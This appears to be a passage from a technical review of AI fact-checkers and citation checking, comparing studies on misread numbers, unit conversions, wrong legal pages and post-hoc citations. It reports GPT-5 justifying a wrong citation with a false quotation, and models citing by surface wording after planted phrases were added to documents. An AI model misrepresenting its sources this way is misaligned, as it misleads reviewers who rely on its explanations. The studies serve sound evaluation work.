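For example, 9.2 divided by 92 is 0.1, which has a logarithm of −1, so the checker reports a "scale error". The checker converts 500 mmol/L to 0.5 mol/L, which makes the ratio 1 and the logarithm 0, so the summary passes. In the revenue example, the checker would catch thousands misread as millions, which gives a logarithm of 3, but would miss a figure read from the wrong year, which gives a logarithm of about −0.03. The published procedure has no separate test for small numerical changes, although they are relation errors under Zhang's definitions.

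Zhang compared this checker with six existing fact-checking models, an entailment model trained for the task, and three large language models. The main score is macro-F1, the average of a checker's F1 scores on the five classes. F1 combines precision (the share of items the checker puts in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's items that it finds). A perfect score is 1.

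| Checker | Macro-F1 | F1 on the "correct" class |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 0.073 | 0.363 |
| VeriFastScore | 0.073 | 0.363 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.155 | 0.000 |
| FactCG | 0.184 | 0.440 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.229 | 0.353 |
| ModernBERT, general entailment training | 0.275 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck | 0.295 | 0.714 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.537 | 0.413 |
| ModernBERT, trained on this task | 0.899 | 0.855 |
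| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.908 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.951 | 0.957 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.973 | 0.983 |

All six existing fact-checkers scored zero on scale errors, but this doesn't support Zhang's conclusion that none of them detected a wrong magnitude. These models decide only whether the evidence supports a claim, so Zhang used a fixed rule to convert their verdicts into the five classes. The rule labeled supported summaries "correct". It labeled a rejected summary "unsupported" if the summary contained a trigger phrase, "relation error" if it reversed a comparison, and "unit error" otherwise. It never returned "scale error", so a model that rejected all 240 scale errors would still have scored zero on them.

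The rule also lowers the score for unit errors, because it puts rejected scale errors in that class. Suppose a checker made no mistakes about support, and the rule sorted every unsupported claim and relation error correctly. The checker would score 1 on three classes, 0 on scale errors, and about 0.66 on unit errors, since 240 of the 476 items put in that class would be scale errors. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.73.

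The "correct" column is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how the rule sorts the rejected summaries. The language models are still well ahead, with 0.957 for GPT-5.5 against 0.714 for MiniCheck. VeriFastScore's results are the same as if it had accepted every summary, and Granite Guardian did not correctly accept any. Results this extreme may reflect a problem in running the models or interpreting their output.

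The large models' scores also call for some caution, because language models wrote and labelled the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini then labelled them separately, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the 140 cases where they disagreed. Opus 4.7 was therefore graded partly against its own decisions, probably on the hardest items. DeepSeek V4-Flash, which had no part in the labelling, scored lowest of the three. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 47. The other three were borderline between scale and relation errors.

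### A correct temperature in other units

The trained ModernBERT model did worst on the "correct" class, and Zhang traced much of the problem to unit conversions. The model accepted 96.7 per cent of quantities that summaries repeated in their original units, but only 36.5 per cent (66 of 181) of those Zhang rewrote in equivalent units, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K. It labelled 99 of the others as scale errors, apparently because it had learned to treat a changed number as wrong.

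These are false alarms, since the rewritten summaries were correct. The model did much better with changes of wording, accepting all 22 summaries in which Zhang had replaced a word such as "higher" with a synonym. Larger models make the same mistake less often. DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 16.6 per cent of the conversions.

Even the rule-based checker, which was built to convert units, accepted only 48.1 per cent. It also has to extract and match the quantities, and a mistake in either step can still produce a wrong verdict.

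To repair the trained model, Zhang used the conversion rules to generate about 155 more correct summaries in different units for each training run. The share of conversions the model accepted rose to 98.2 per cent, and its macro-F1 on the main test stayed about the same, at 0.902. On SciFact-Open, a separate set of 206 scientific claims, accuracy rose from 79.6 to 83.0 per cent, or about seven more claims judged correctly.

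The same program generated the training examples and the test conversions, so the result shows that the model learned these particular conversions, not that it can do the arithmetic. Every conversion in the test was correct, so a model that accepted any familiar change of units would also have passed. A stricter test would include wrong conversions, such as 95 °C rewritten as 386.15 K.

### Changed numbers in published claims

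Zhang's summaries came from a language model. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) instead started with claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated, each with its evidence. They changed the numbers in true claims to make them false, for example by turning revenue of 5,000,000 dollars into "fifty million dollars". In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) repeated the test with newer models and tried to train smaller ones to do better.

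The table gives the share of true claims each model accepted, then the share of altered claims it rejected. The GPT-5 results are from 2025 and the others are from 2026, but all the models were tested on nearly the same claims. The last two columns show Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after training on unaltered claims alone and after training on both unaltered and altered claims.

| Claim | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, unaltered claims | Qwen3-8B, both |
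|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 76.2% | 78.1% | 86.4% | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| "About" a wrong value | 93.5% | 92.7% | 85.1% | 8.6% | 95.7% |
| Range that excludes the true value | 92.0% | 93.4% | 82.4% | 9.5% | 95.8% |
| Random number of the same length | 89.2% | 90.1% | 87.0% | 12.5% | 99.5% |
| Different number, switched between digits and words | 86.4% | 86.1% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 96.3% |
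| Minus sign added to a percentage | 33.3% | 39.2% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| Number replaced with # signs | 19.7% | 17.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 74.0 per cent of the altered claims overall, but the last two rows lower that figure. A claim whose number has been blanked out is incomplete, and it's debatable whether it is false. In the other rows, which contain ordinary numerical changes, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected about 90 per cent of the claims.

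It also rejected 22 per cent of the true claims. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because Aarnes and Setty removed the fact-checkers' own summaries from the evidence. The 2025 paper measures robustness by subtracting the share of true claims accepted from the share of altered claims rejected. On that measure, GPT-5 appears to improve by 17 points when a claim puts "about" before a wrong value. But a model that rejects more claims of every kind would also appear to improve, so the two rates are better read separately.

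When the prompt included examples of altered claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning rejected 88.2 per cent of the claims with an added minus sign, up from 58.8 per cent. But it also accepted fewer of the unaltered true claims, 63.1 per cent compared with 71.5 per cent without the examples.

Training Qwen3-8B only on unaltered claims made it very good at accepting true claims and almost useless at rejecting altered ones. Claims that closely resemble the evidence but contain a wrong number are rare in ordinary training data, so the model could do well by relying on the resemblance. A developer who tested it only on unaltered claims would have seen accuracy on true claims rise from 86.4 to 95.8 per cent and might have concluded that the model had become a better checker.

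Training on altered claims fixed this, but mainly for the kinds of change in the training data. When Aarnes and Setty left claims with # signs out of training, the model rejected only 13 per cent of them. When they left out changes between digits and words, its success on those fell to 62 per cent. The model still did well on other kinds of change that were left out. A model trained without claims that used "about" with a wrong value still rejected 98 per cent of them.

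The training also failed to carry over when the number changed in the evidence instead of the claim. Aarnes and Setty tested this with VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. They used 5,227 pairs in which the two versions differed only by a number, and one supported the claim while the other refuted it. Without this training, Qwen3-8B got both versions right in 84.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 54.5 per cent for the model trained on altered claims.

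In a typical mistake, the trained model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a film having "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have checked whether the two numbers were close, not whether the claim followed from the evidence. That shortcut works when a planted error moves the number far from the evidence, but it fails when the claim sets a threshold, as in the question about revenue over $40 million. Training on both datasets raised accuracy to 98 per cent on each. A checker can therefore learn both skills, but its score on one doesn't predict its score on the other.

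### One wrong detail in a meeting answer

In the tests above, the checker compared a single claim with a short piece of evidence. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in longer answers about 20 meeting transcripts. GPT-5.2 introduced one factual error into each of 239 answers that their LLM judge had rated as good. It also had to quote the part of the transcript that contradicted the error, and a program confirmed that the quotation appeared in the transcript.

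The judge, which also ran on GPT-5.2, then graded the altered answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. The researchers counted an error as caught if either grade was 3 or lower. The judge caught 219 of the 239 errors, or 91.6 per cent. The paper's results table is inconsistent with its text about which errors the judge missed.

| Planted error | Answers | Missed, according to the table | Missed, according to the text |
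|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 56 | 12 | 14 |
| Reversed claim | 58 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented detail | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong speaker | 95 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong time or order of events | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The judge caught 78.6 per cent of changed numbers according to the table, or 75 per cent according to the text. Either figure is the lowest detection rate for any type of error. The researchers report that the typical miss was a single altered digit in an otherwise correct and well-organised answer.

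All 12 errors of time were caught, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 74 per cent, which is no better than for numbers. These errors also concerned when something happened in a meeting, and judging that is a different task from choosing the right year in a set of accounts.

All 20 missed answers received a grade of 4, which Khairy and colleagues take as a sign that the judge detected a drop in quality. But they had selected answers with grades of 4 or 5, so an answer that started at 4 hadn't dropped. Rejecting every answer graded below 5 would have caught all 20 errors, but it would also have rejected every sound answer graded 4.

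The experiment gives no false-alarm rate because the researchers used only answers that the judge had already accepted. In a separate test on 90 answers, some of them incomplete, the judge found 81 per cent of the bad answers, and 85 per cent of the answers it flagged were bad. Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges supplied the reference grades for that test.

### The right case, the wrong page

Lawyers in the United States usually cite both a court case and the page that supports their point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Some alterations replaced the case with an unrelated one, while others changed only the page. A model received the paragraph containing the citation, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to decide whether the source supported the point.

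A citation to the wrong page tests whether a checker examines the passage closely or only matches its topic, since two pages of the same case often discuss the same dispute in the same vocabulary. This error is not a misreading in the sense used so far, because the citation points to the wrong passage.

The table shows results on court opinions for five of the fourteen model configurations that Verma tested. The stricter prompt told the model to check that any quoted words were on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched.

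| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong page caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations rejected, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
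| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9% | 59.5% | 43.7% | 82.6% | 64.2% |

Every configuration caught nearly all the wrong cases. Without the stricter prompt, however, none caught more than 61 per cent of the wrong pages in court opinions. For briefs, the range was 52 to 83 per cent. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because a court can make the same point on two pages. Three legal analysts reviewed a sample of 23 citations from each collection, and their verdicts matched Verma's labels 88 per cent of the time for opinions and 84 per cent for briefs.

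In one example, an opinion quoted a ruling that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation. Its explanation would have misled a reviewer who read nothing else, because it included a false claim that the point about context was explicit on that page, with a quotation that wasn't there. GPT-5's explanations included a similar claim for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed.

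Many of these errors can be found without a language model. Most of the altered citations came with a verbatim quotation, and in 92 per cent of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. A program that searches the page for the quotation would have flagged those. It would also raise some false alarms, for example where a lawyer had shortened the quotation or changed a word in square brackets.

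Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models more sceptical of all citations without making them more selective. The results on court opinions support this for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. Opus was 8.9 times as likely to reject a wrong page as a valid citation without the prompt (36.5 divided by 4.1), and 10.1 times as likely with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ratio fell from 5.0 to 2.1, so its rejections became much weaker evidence of an error, even though it caught more errors.

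### False alarms and claim normalisation

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why checkers reject sound claims. Its system checks statements that peer reviewers make about a scientific paper. As a control, the researchers extracted 500 claims from the papers, so that every claim had support somewhere in the text. Five language models, each with four search methods, accepted between 74 and 90 per cent of these claims.

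The researchers inspected 150 of the failures, 30 from each model. In 83, the model had the right passage but didn't mark the claim as supported because the passage didn't repeat some detail, such as an exact count. In another 54, the search component hadn't found the supporting passage, so the model was right that the text it was given didn't support the claim. In the other 13, the software couldn't read the model's output.

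Telling a model to ignore such details would reduce the false alarms, but an exact count is the kind of detail that a misreading gets wrong. Retrieving more text when a detail is missing may work better. This control set contains no false claims, so it can't show how either change would affect false passes.

The models did much worse on 800 claims from real reviews, but the reference labels may be part of the reason. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues labelled each claim twice, once from the discussion between authors and reviewers and once from the paper itself. The two labels matched for 175 claims, and about 163 would match by chance given how often each label occurs. Whether the authors conceded a point evidently differs from whether the paper supports it, so we can't expect a checker that reads only the paper to determine both.

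Some false alarms occur because a claim and its source express the same thing in different forms. Claim normalisation addresses this by rewriting the claim in a standard form before checking it. Zhang's rule-based checker standardises units and notation. Peerify normalises sentences, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, to split each review comment into separate statements that make sense on their own.

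The rewriting can introduce errors. When another model audited Qwen3-4B's statements, it scored them 0.45 out of 1 for containing exactly one assertion and 0.52 for being understandable without the surrounding text. For example, an answer might read "Revenue from continuing operations was $48.2 million. It rose by 8 per cent." If the software rewrites the second sentence as "Revenue rose by 8 per cent", it drops the qualifier "from continuing operations", and the checker may reject a claim that the answer never made.

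The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the answer dropped the qualifier and the rewriting model can see the source, the model may put "from continuing operations" back in. The checker would then pass the corrected claim while the user reads the wrong one. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the rewriting model only the question and the answer.

### How much a warning is worth

How far a user can trust a warning depends on how common errors are as well as on the checker's detection rate. Suppose 5 per cent of claims are wrong and a checker catches 78.6 per cent of them, the rate for changed numbers in the meeting test. Suppose also that it rejects 5 per cent of correct claims, a figure assumed here because that test gives none.

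Of 1,000 claims, 50 are wrong. The checker flags about 39 of these and accepts about 11. It also flags 47 or 48 of the 950 correct claims. That makes about 87 flags, of which 45 per cent are real errors. Of the 913 claims it accepts, about 1.2 per cent are wrong, down from 5 per cent before the check.

If only 1 per cent of claims were wrong, 14 per cent of the flags would be correct. If 20 per cent were wrong, 80 per cent of the flags would be correct, but 5.3 per cent of the accepted claims would be wrong. The same checker may therefore seem to raise too many false alarms on a good model and seem reliable on a bad one, although its error rates are the same.

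The next table keeps the error rate at 5 per cent and adds results from Verma's test on court opinions, treating every error as a wrong page.

| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are real | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting judge, changed numbers | 78.6% | 5% (assumed) | 87 | 45% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 57 | 32% | 3.4% |
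| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 51.5% | 5.1% | 74 | 35% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 154 | 19% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter prompt | 73.2% | 19.5% | 222 | 16% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt | 82.6% | 64.2% | 651 | 6% | 2.5% |

GPT-4o-mini with the stricter prompt catches the most errors in the table, but it accepts so few claims that the errors it misses still make up 2.5 per cent of the claims it accepts. That is about the same rate as GPT-5.4 without the stricter prompt, which flags less than a quarter as many claims. The best setting depends on what a reviewer's time costs and how much harm an undetected error does. A law firm might be willing to review 222 flagged claims to reduce errors in its filings, while a search company that can't have people review its answers might prefer Opus.

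False alarms also add up over long answers. If an answer contains ten claims, all correct, and the checker independently rejects 5 per cent of correct claims, it will flag at least one claim in about 40 per cent of such answers. A developer who blocks any answer with a flagged claim would lose these correct answers.

The error rate among accepted claims does not include correct answers that rest on a misread source. Checkers accept these answers as often as any other correct answer.

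### Combining checkers

Using two checkers together might catch more errors, since different checkers make different mistakes. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C paired an entailment classifier with each of three small language models in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), and tested the pairs on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Each pair called a claim supported or contradicted only if both checkers agreed, and otherwise returned "not enough evidence".

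Combining the verdicts lowered the macro-F1 of all three language models. For Qwen3 8B, the best of them, it fell from 0.794 to 0.739. The combination corrected 11 of Qwen3's mistakes but overrode 133 of its correct answers.

Much of the trouble came from the entailment classifier, which scored only 0.316 by itself. For each of five retrieved sentences, it estimated the probability that the sentence supported the claim, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers combined the sentences' scores but left out the "neither" probabilities so that irrelevant sentences wouldn't outweigh a relevant one. They divided the combined support score by the sum of the support and contradiction scores. A result of at least 0.52 gave a verdict of "support", and a result of 0.48 or less gave "contradict".

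This leaves only a narrow band for "not enough evidence". In one case, the classifier put 97 per cent of its probability on "neither", but its verdict was "support" because the remaining 3 per cent favoured support, with a ratio of 0.551. The correct label was "not enough evidence". The classifier was right on only 5 per cent of the claims with that label, so its disagreement with a language model was poor evidence that the language model was wrong.

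Macro-F1 may not be the right measure for every user, however. Someone who wants to publish only supported claims cares most about how many unsupported ones get through. Mistral 7B alone wrongly called 236 claims supported, and the paper's precision and recall figures imply that the combination cut this to about 117. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell from 97 to about 50. But the combination also correctly accepted about 170 fewer claims than Mistral alone, and about 140 fewer than Llama alone. A cautious publisher might accept that tradeoff, although replacing Mistral with Qwen3 would have been better, since Qwen3 alone wrongly accepted only 37 claims.

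Zhang also tried combining checkers. One method used the rule-based checker's verdict when it matched the trained model's and the trained model's verdict otherwise, so it always returned the trained model's verdict and couldn't improve on it. Training the model on the rule-based checker's labels reduced macro-F1 from 0.899 to 0.622, because only 53 per cent of those labels were right. The conversion rules helped only when Zhang used them to generate training examples whose labels were certain.

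In principle, combining two good checkers can greatly reduce either missed errors or false alarms. Suppose that 5 per cent of claims are wrong, that each checker catches 78.6 per cent of the wrong claims and rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones, and that the checkers' mistakes are independent. With one checker, about 1.2 per cent of accepted claims are wrong. Rejecting a claim when either checker objects lowers this to about 0.3 per cent, but only 34 per cent of the rejected claims are wrong. Rejecting a claim only when both object raises that share to 93 per cent, but leaves errors in 2 per cent of the accepted claims.

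The weakest assumption in this calculation is that checkers miss errors independently. Two language models that both accept a citation because its topic matches will often miss the same wrong page, so running the second adds little. A checker that works differently, such as a search for the quoted words or a unit conversion, is more likely to catch what a language model misses.

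## Experiments on whether the cited passage produced the answer

The checkers described so far compare a finished answer with its source, so they can't distinguish identical answers that a model reached in different ways. To learn how a model reached an answer, researchers have to intervene by editing the source and asking again, removing a passage and measuring the effect, or examining the model's internal computation.

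### Editing one detail of the source

In the invented accounts, revenue from continuing operations was 48,200 thousand dollars in the year to June 2025 and 44,600 thousand the year before. The question is whether the 2025 figure exceeded $40 million, and the correct answer is "yes". A tester can find out how a model reached that answer by editing one detail at a time and repeating the question. The table shows the expected answer after each edit if the model still uses the same method.

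| How the model reached "yes" | 2025 figure becomes 31,700 | 2024 figure becomes 31,700 | Unit becomes "in dollars" | "Continuing" becomes "discontinued" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the passage correctly | No | Yes | No | Passage doesn't say |
| Read the 2024 column | Yes | No | No | Passage doesn't say |
| Ignored the unit and assumed millions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passage doesn't say |
| Ignored the words "from continuing operations" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
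| Answered from memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the 2025 figure should change the answer to "no". If the model still answers "yes", it may have misread the column or the unit, or answered from memory. Lowering the 2024 figure should make no difference, so a change to "no" is strong evidence that the model read the wrong column. Changing the unit to "in dollars" reduces revenue to $48,200, so a model that still answers "yes" either ignored the unit or didn't use the passage. Editing the qualifier leaves the passage without an answer, which exposes a model that takes any revenue figure it finds. No single edit identifies every cause, but all four together do, because each cause produces a different pattern of answers.

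Real results would be less clear. Wallat and colleagues include this kind of test in their conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or turn to other evidence or its memory. The second possibility makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret. A model may have used the 2025 figure the first time, then answered "yes" from memory because 31,700 conflicted with its memory of the company. Testers can avoid this problem by using an invented company. They also have to edit anything else that depends on the figure, such as "revenue rose by 8 per cent", or the model could work out the old value.

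The test also examines a new run, not the one that produced the original answer. If a model misreads the passage at random in one run out of ten, its answer on a rerun will follow the edit nine times out of ten, even when the original answer rested on a misreading. Repeating each version many times shows how often the model misreads the passage, but not whether it did so in the original run.

### Moving a citation with planted words

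Wallat and colleagues did not run that test, but they did test another of their conditions, that adding irrelevant text should not move a citation. They count a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and influenced it. The published version of their paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, gives an example of a document that influences an answer without supporting it. A model might answer "Berlin" after reading only that Bonn is no longer the German capital. Citing that document would reflect what the model used, but the document doesn't say that Berlin is the capital.

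The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support an answer, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

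How often Command R+ cited the altered document depended on which document received the phrase. The rate was 12 per cent (116 of 936) for random documents, 55 per cent for documents the model had already cited for something else, and 57 per cent for documents it had judged relevant but had not cited. These percentages appear to cover only the 63 to 70 per cent of reruns in which the phrase came up again. Over all reruns, the 57 per cent would fall to roughly 36 to 40 per cent.

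"Up to 57%" is therefore the success rate of one kind of planting, with one model and one set of questions, not the share of ordinary citations that a model invents after the fact. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a work on the design of trustworthy AI systems, nevertheless restates it as a finding about citations in current RAG systems. The restatement drops the qualifiers, as in the cases described in earlier sections, although the original abstract makes this easy to do by mentioning only "up to 57% of the citations".

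The experiment also can't establish that the answers came from memory. Command R+ may have taken the answer from the right passage and then chosen its citation by matching words. The citation would then be unreliable, but the answer would still come from the documents. Command R+ can also attach several documents to one phrase, so some reruns may have kept the original citation and added the planted one.

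Khan and Bhuyan removed that ambiguity by requiring exactly one citation per sentence. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

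The experiments also included a control, the same input without the planted words. Subtracting the control rate from the planted rate gives the effect of the planting. For passages the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, because removing the words restores the original input and the model, run without randomness, repeats its original answer. The planted words moved the citation for 14.0 per cent of claims on Natural Questions, and for 14.8, 9.1 and 2.9 per cent on three other sets of questions. The lowest rate came from the only set not based on Wikipedia. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, gave broadly similar results.

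The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited all 69 such passages without the planted words, because the researchers had selected passages it was already citing. Without this control, the 58 it cited after planting would have looked like widespread post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the particular phrase, so their 55 per cent may not include citations the model would have made anyway, but they report no control.

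Khan and Bhuyan's figure of one unfaithful citation in seven therefore measures, more exactly, the share of citations that four planted words can move. A citation that doesn't move may still be unfaithful, because a model that answers from memory can cite the passage that fits best and keep citing it when a worse match appears. If the citation does move, this shows that the model cited by surface wording in that case, however it found the answer.

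### Removing the passage

A more direct test of whether a model needed a passage is to take the passage away. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for this:

*score* = P(claim, with the document) − P(claim, without the document)

Suppose a model gives the revenue figure with probability 0.95 when it has the accounts and 0.10 when it doesn't. The score is 0.85, so the answer depends heavily on the document. For the capital of Germany, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.98, which gives a score of 0.01.

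A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the document. The model may have taken "Berlin" from the document even though it would have given the same answer without it. The score can also be low when two documents contain the same figure, because removing either leaves the other. A misreading can still produce a high score. Removing the revenue line takes away both columns, so a model that read 2024 instead of 2025 gets the same high score as one that read the line correctly. Van Dort and Heuss similarly point out that existing removal methods often delete whole sentences and can miss finer influences.

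### Right answers that cite the wrong region

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests citations within long documents, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs that average about 41 pages. To build the test, the researchers looked for the evidence behind each question by hiding one element at a time, such as a paragraph or table, and asking a strong model to answer. If the model failed, they labelled the hidden element crucial. They discarded questions for which no single element was crucial and questions that a model could answer without any document.

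The tested models received images of the pages and had to return an answer with boxes around the evidence. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 and also scored how well the boxed evidence supported it. A response passed if the answer scored at least 4 and either the evidence scored at least 4 or the boxes matched at least 60 per cent of the crucial elements.

| Model | Average answer mark, out of 100 | Responses with a correct answer and acceptable evidence |
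|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5% |

The first column is an average mark, not a share of correct answers, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the rate of correct answers with bad citations. In a breakdown of each model's failures, 34.8 to 51.7 per cent had a correct answer but cited the wrong page or element. If that range holds for GPT-5.4, which failed 41 per cent of the questions, it answered correctly but cited the wrong place on 14 to 21 per cent of all questions. Boxes that were merely imprecise made up at most 5 per cent of failures.

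Ma and colleagues call this "attribution hallucination". It shows that a user can't rely on the citation, but it is weaker evidence that the model took its answer from the wrong place. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but cited regions that were blank or incomplete. It can't have read the answer in a blank region, so it probably found the right text and gave the wrong location for it.

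How the developer asks for evidence may therefore matter. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) borrows a method from text-based systems, in which the model quotes its evidence and software finds the quotation on the page. Reinforcement learning without labelled regions raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on the strict measure from 22.4 to 33.8, but about two-thirds of its responses still failed.

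### Looking inside the model

If researchers have access to a model's internals, they can try to trace an answer to its sources without asking the model for citations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call their method for this MIRAGE. It has two main steps:

1. For each token of the answer, MIRAGE compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the documents. It keeps the tokens for which the documents made an unusually large difference.
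2. For each of those tokens, it finds the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then calculates how strongly each word in the documents affects the gap in probability between the two, using gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. The documents containing the most influential words become the citations.

On 1,144 test cases in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 83.4 per cent of the time, or 86.7 per cent after Qi and colleagues tuned it on labelled examples. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2 per cent when given English translations. But the labellers judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. A method that traces influence perfectly should therefore sometimes disagree with them, for instance when a document supports the answer but did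 not influence the model.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily the two ideas can be confused. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. The document said that the code stops the siren after someone has set it off. The model and the entailment classifier both cited this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. But if the model misread the document, a tracing method should have cited it. MIRAGE was right only if the model wrote the sentence without relying on the document, which the example doesn't establish.

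In principle, MIRAGE could help reveal a misread column, because it might trace "44,600" in an answer to that figure in the passage. But the method loses that detail when it converts its results into citations of whole documents. It is also less clear what a trace would reveal when the answer is only "yes". The tests used models with at most seven billion parameters.

van Dort and Heuss looked for the components that decide whether a model adds a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence.

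Their score is the fraction of the difference between the two runs that copying one value restores. Suppose the model's preference for a bracket is +4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying a value from the relevant run raises the preference from −2 to +1, it restores 3 of the 6 points, so the score is 0.5.

No single component controlled citation. In the earliest layer, the model processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and a later signal marked that the same name appeared in the question. Components in layers 10 to 20 passed this signal on, and later components raised the probability of a bracket. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60 per cent of the citation behaviour. Restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent, which suggests that several conditions must hold before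 the model cites.

If the main condition for citing a passage is a shared name, a citation is little evidence that the model read the facts correctly, because a passage about the right company would meet that condition whichever year the model used. Van Dort and Heuss also suggest that the citation process may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. They found that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on citation. However, they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't establish that the two processes are separate.

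Strengthening the identified components by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations. Weakening the components that citation depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several documents, strengthening the components raised the number of responses with both a correct answer and exactly the right citations from 4 to 124 out of 6,808. That is a 31-fold increase but still under 2 per cent, so the mechanism may explain little about citation in more realistic tasks. The results also come from a single small model. On the simple questions, strengthening the components added some unwarranted citations as well as correct ones, so the adjustment mainly changes how readily the model cites.

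### Metrics that measure support instead of use

Most developers can't inspect a model's internals or rerun it with edited sources at scale, so they use automatic attribution scorers. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested whether a scorer that works on one dataset also works on another. It compared eight scorers with human judgements of whether the cited evidence supported an answer, using 1,610 examples from four datasets.

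The table shows the AUROC of four of the scorers on two of the datasets. AUROC is the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 |
| BERTScore, which compares words in context | 0.692 | 0.909 |
| General entailment classifier | 0.904 | 0.531 |
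| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The entailment classifier was the best of the eight scorers on short claims but close to guessing on LFQA. The same classifier was the best scorer on another set of long answers, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. An entailment model with different training scored 0.720 on LFQA, so the problem doesn't affect all entailment models. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, although it was not the best everywhere. Choosing whichever scorer had the best average on the other datasets worked worse than using MiniCheck throughout. An LLM judge avoided the drop on LFQA but cost roughly 100 times as much. Developers therefore need some human labels for documents like their own before they trust a scorer.

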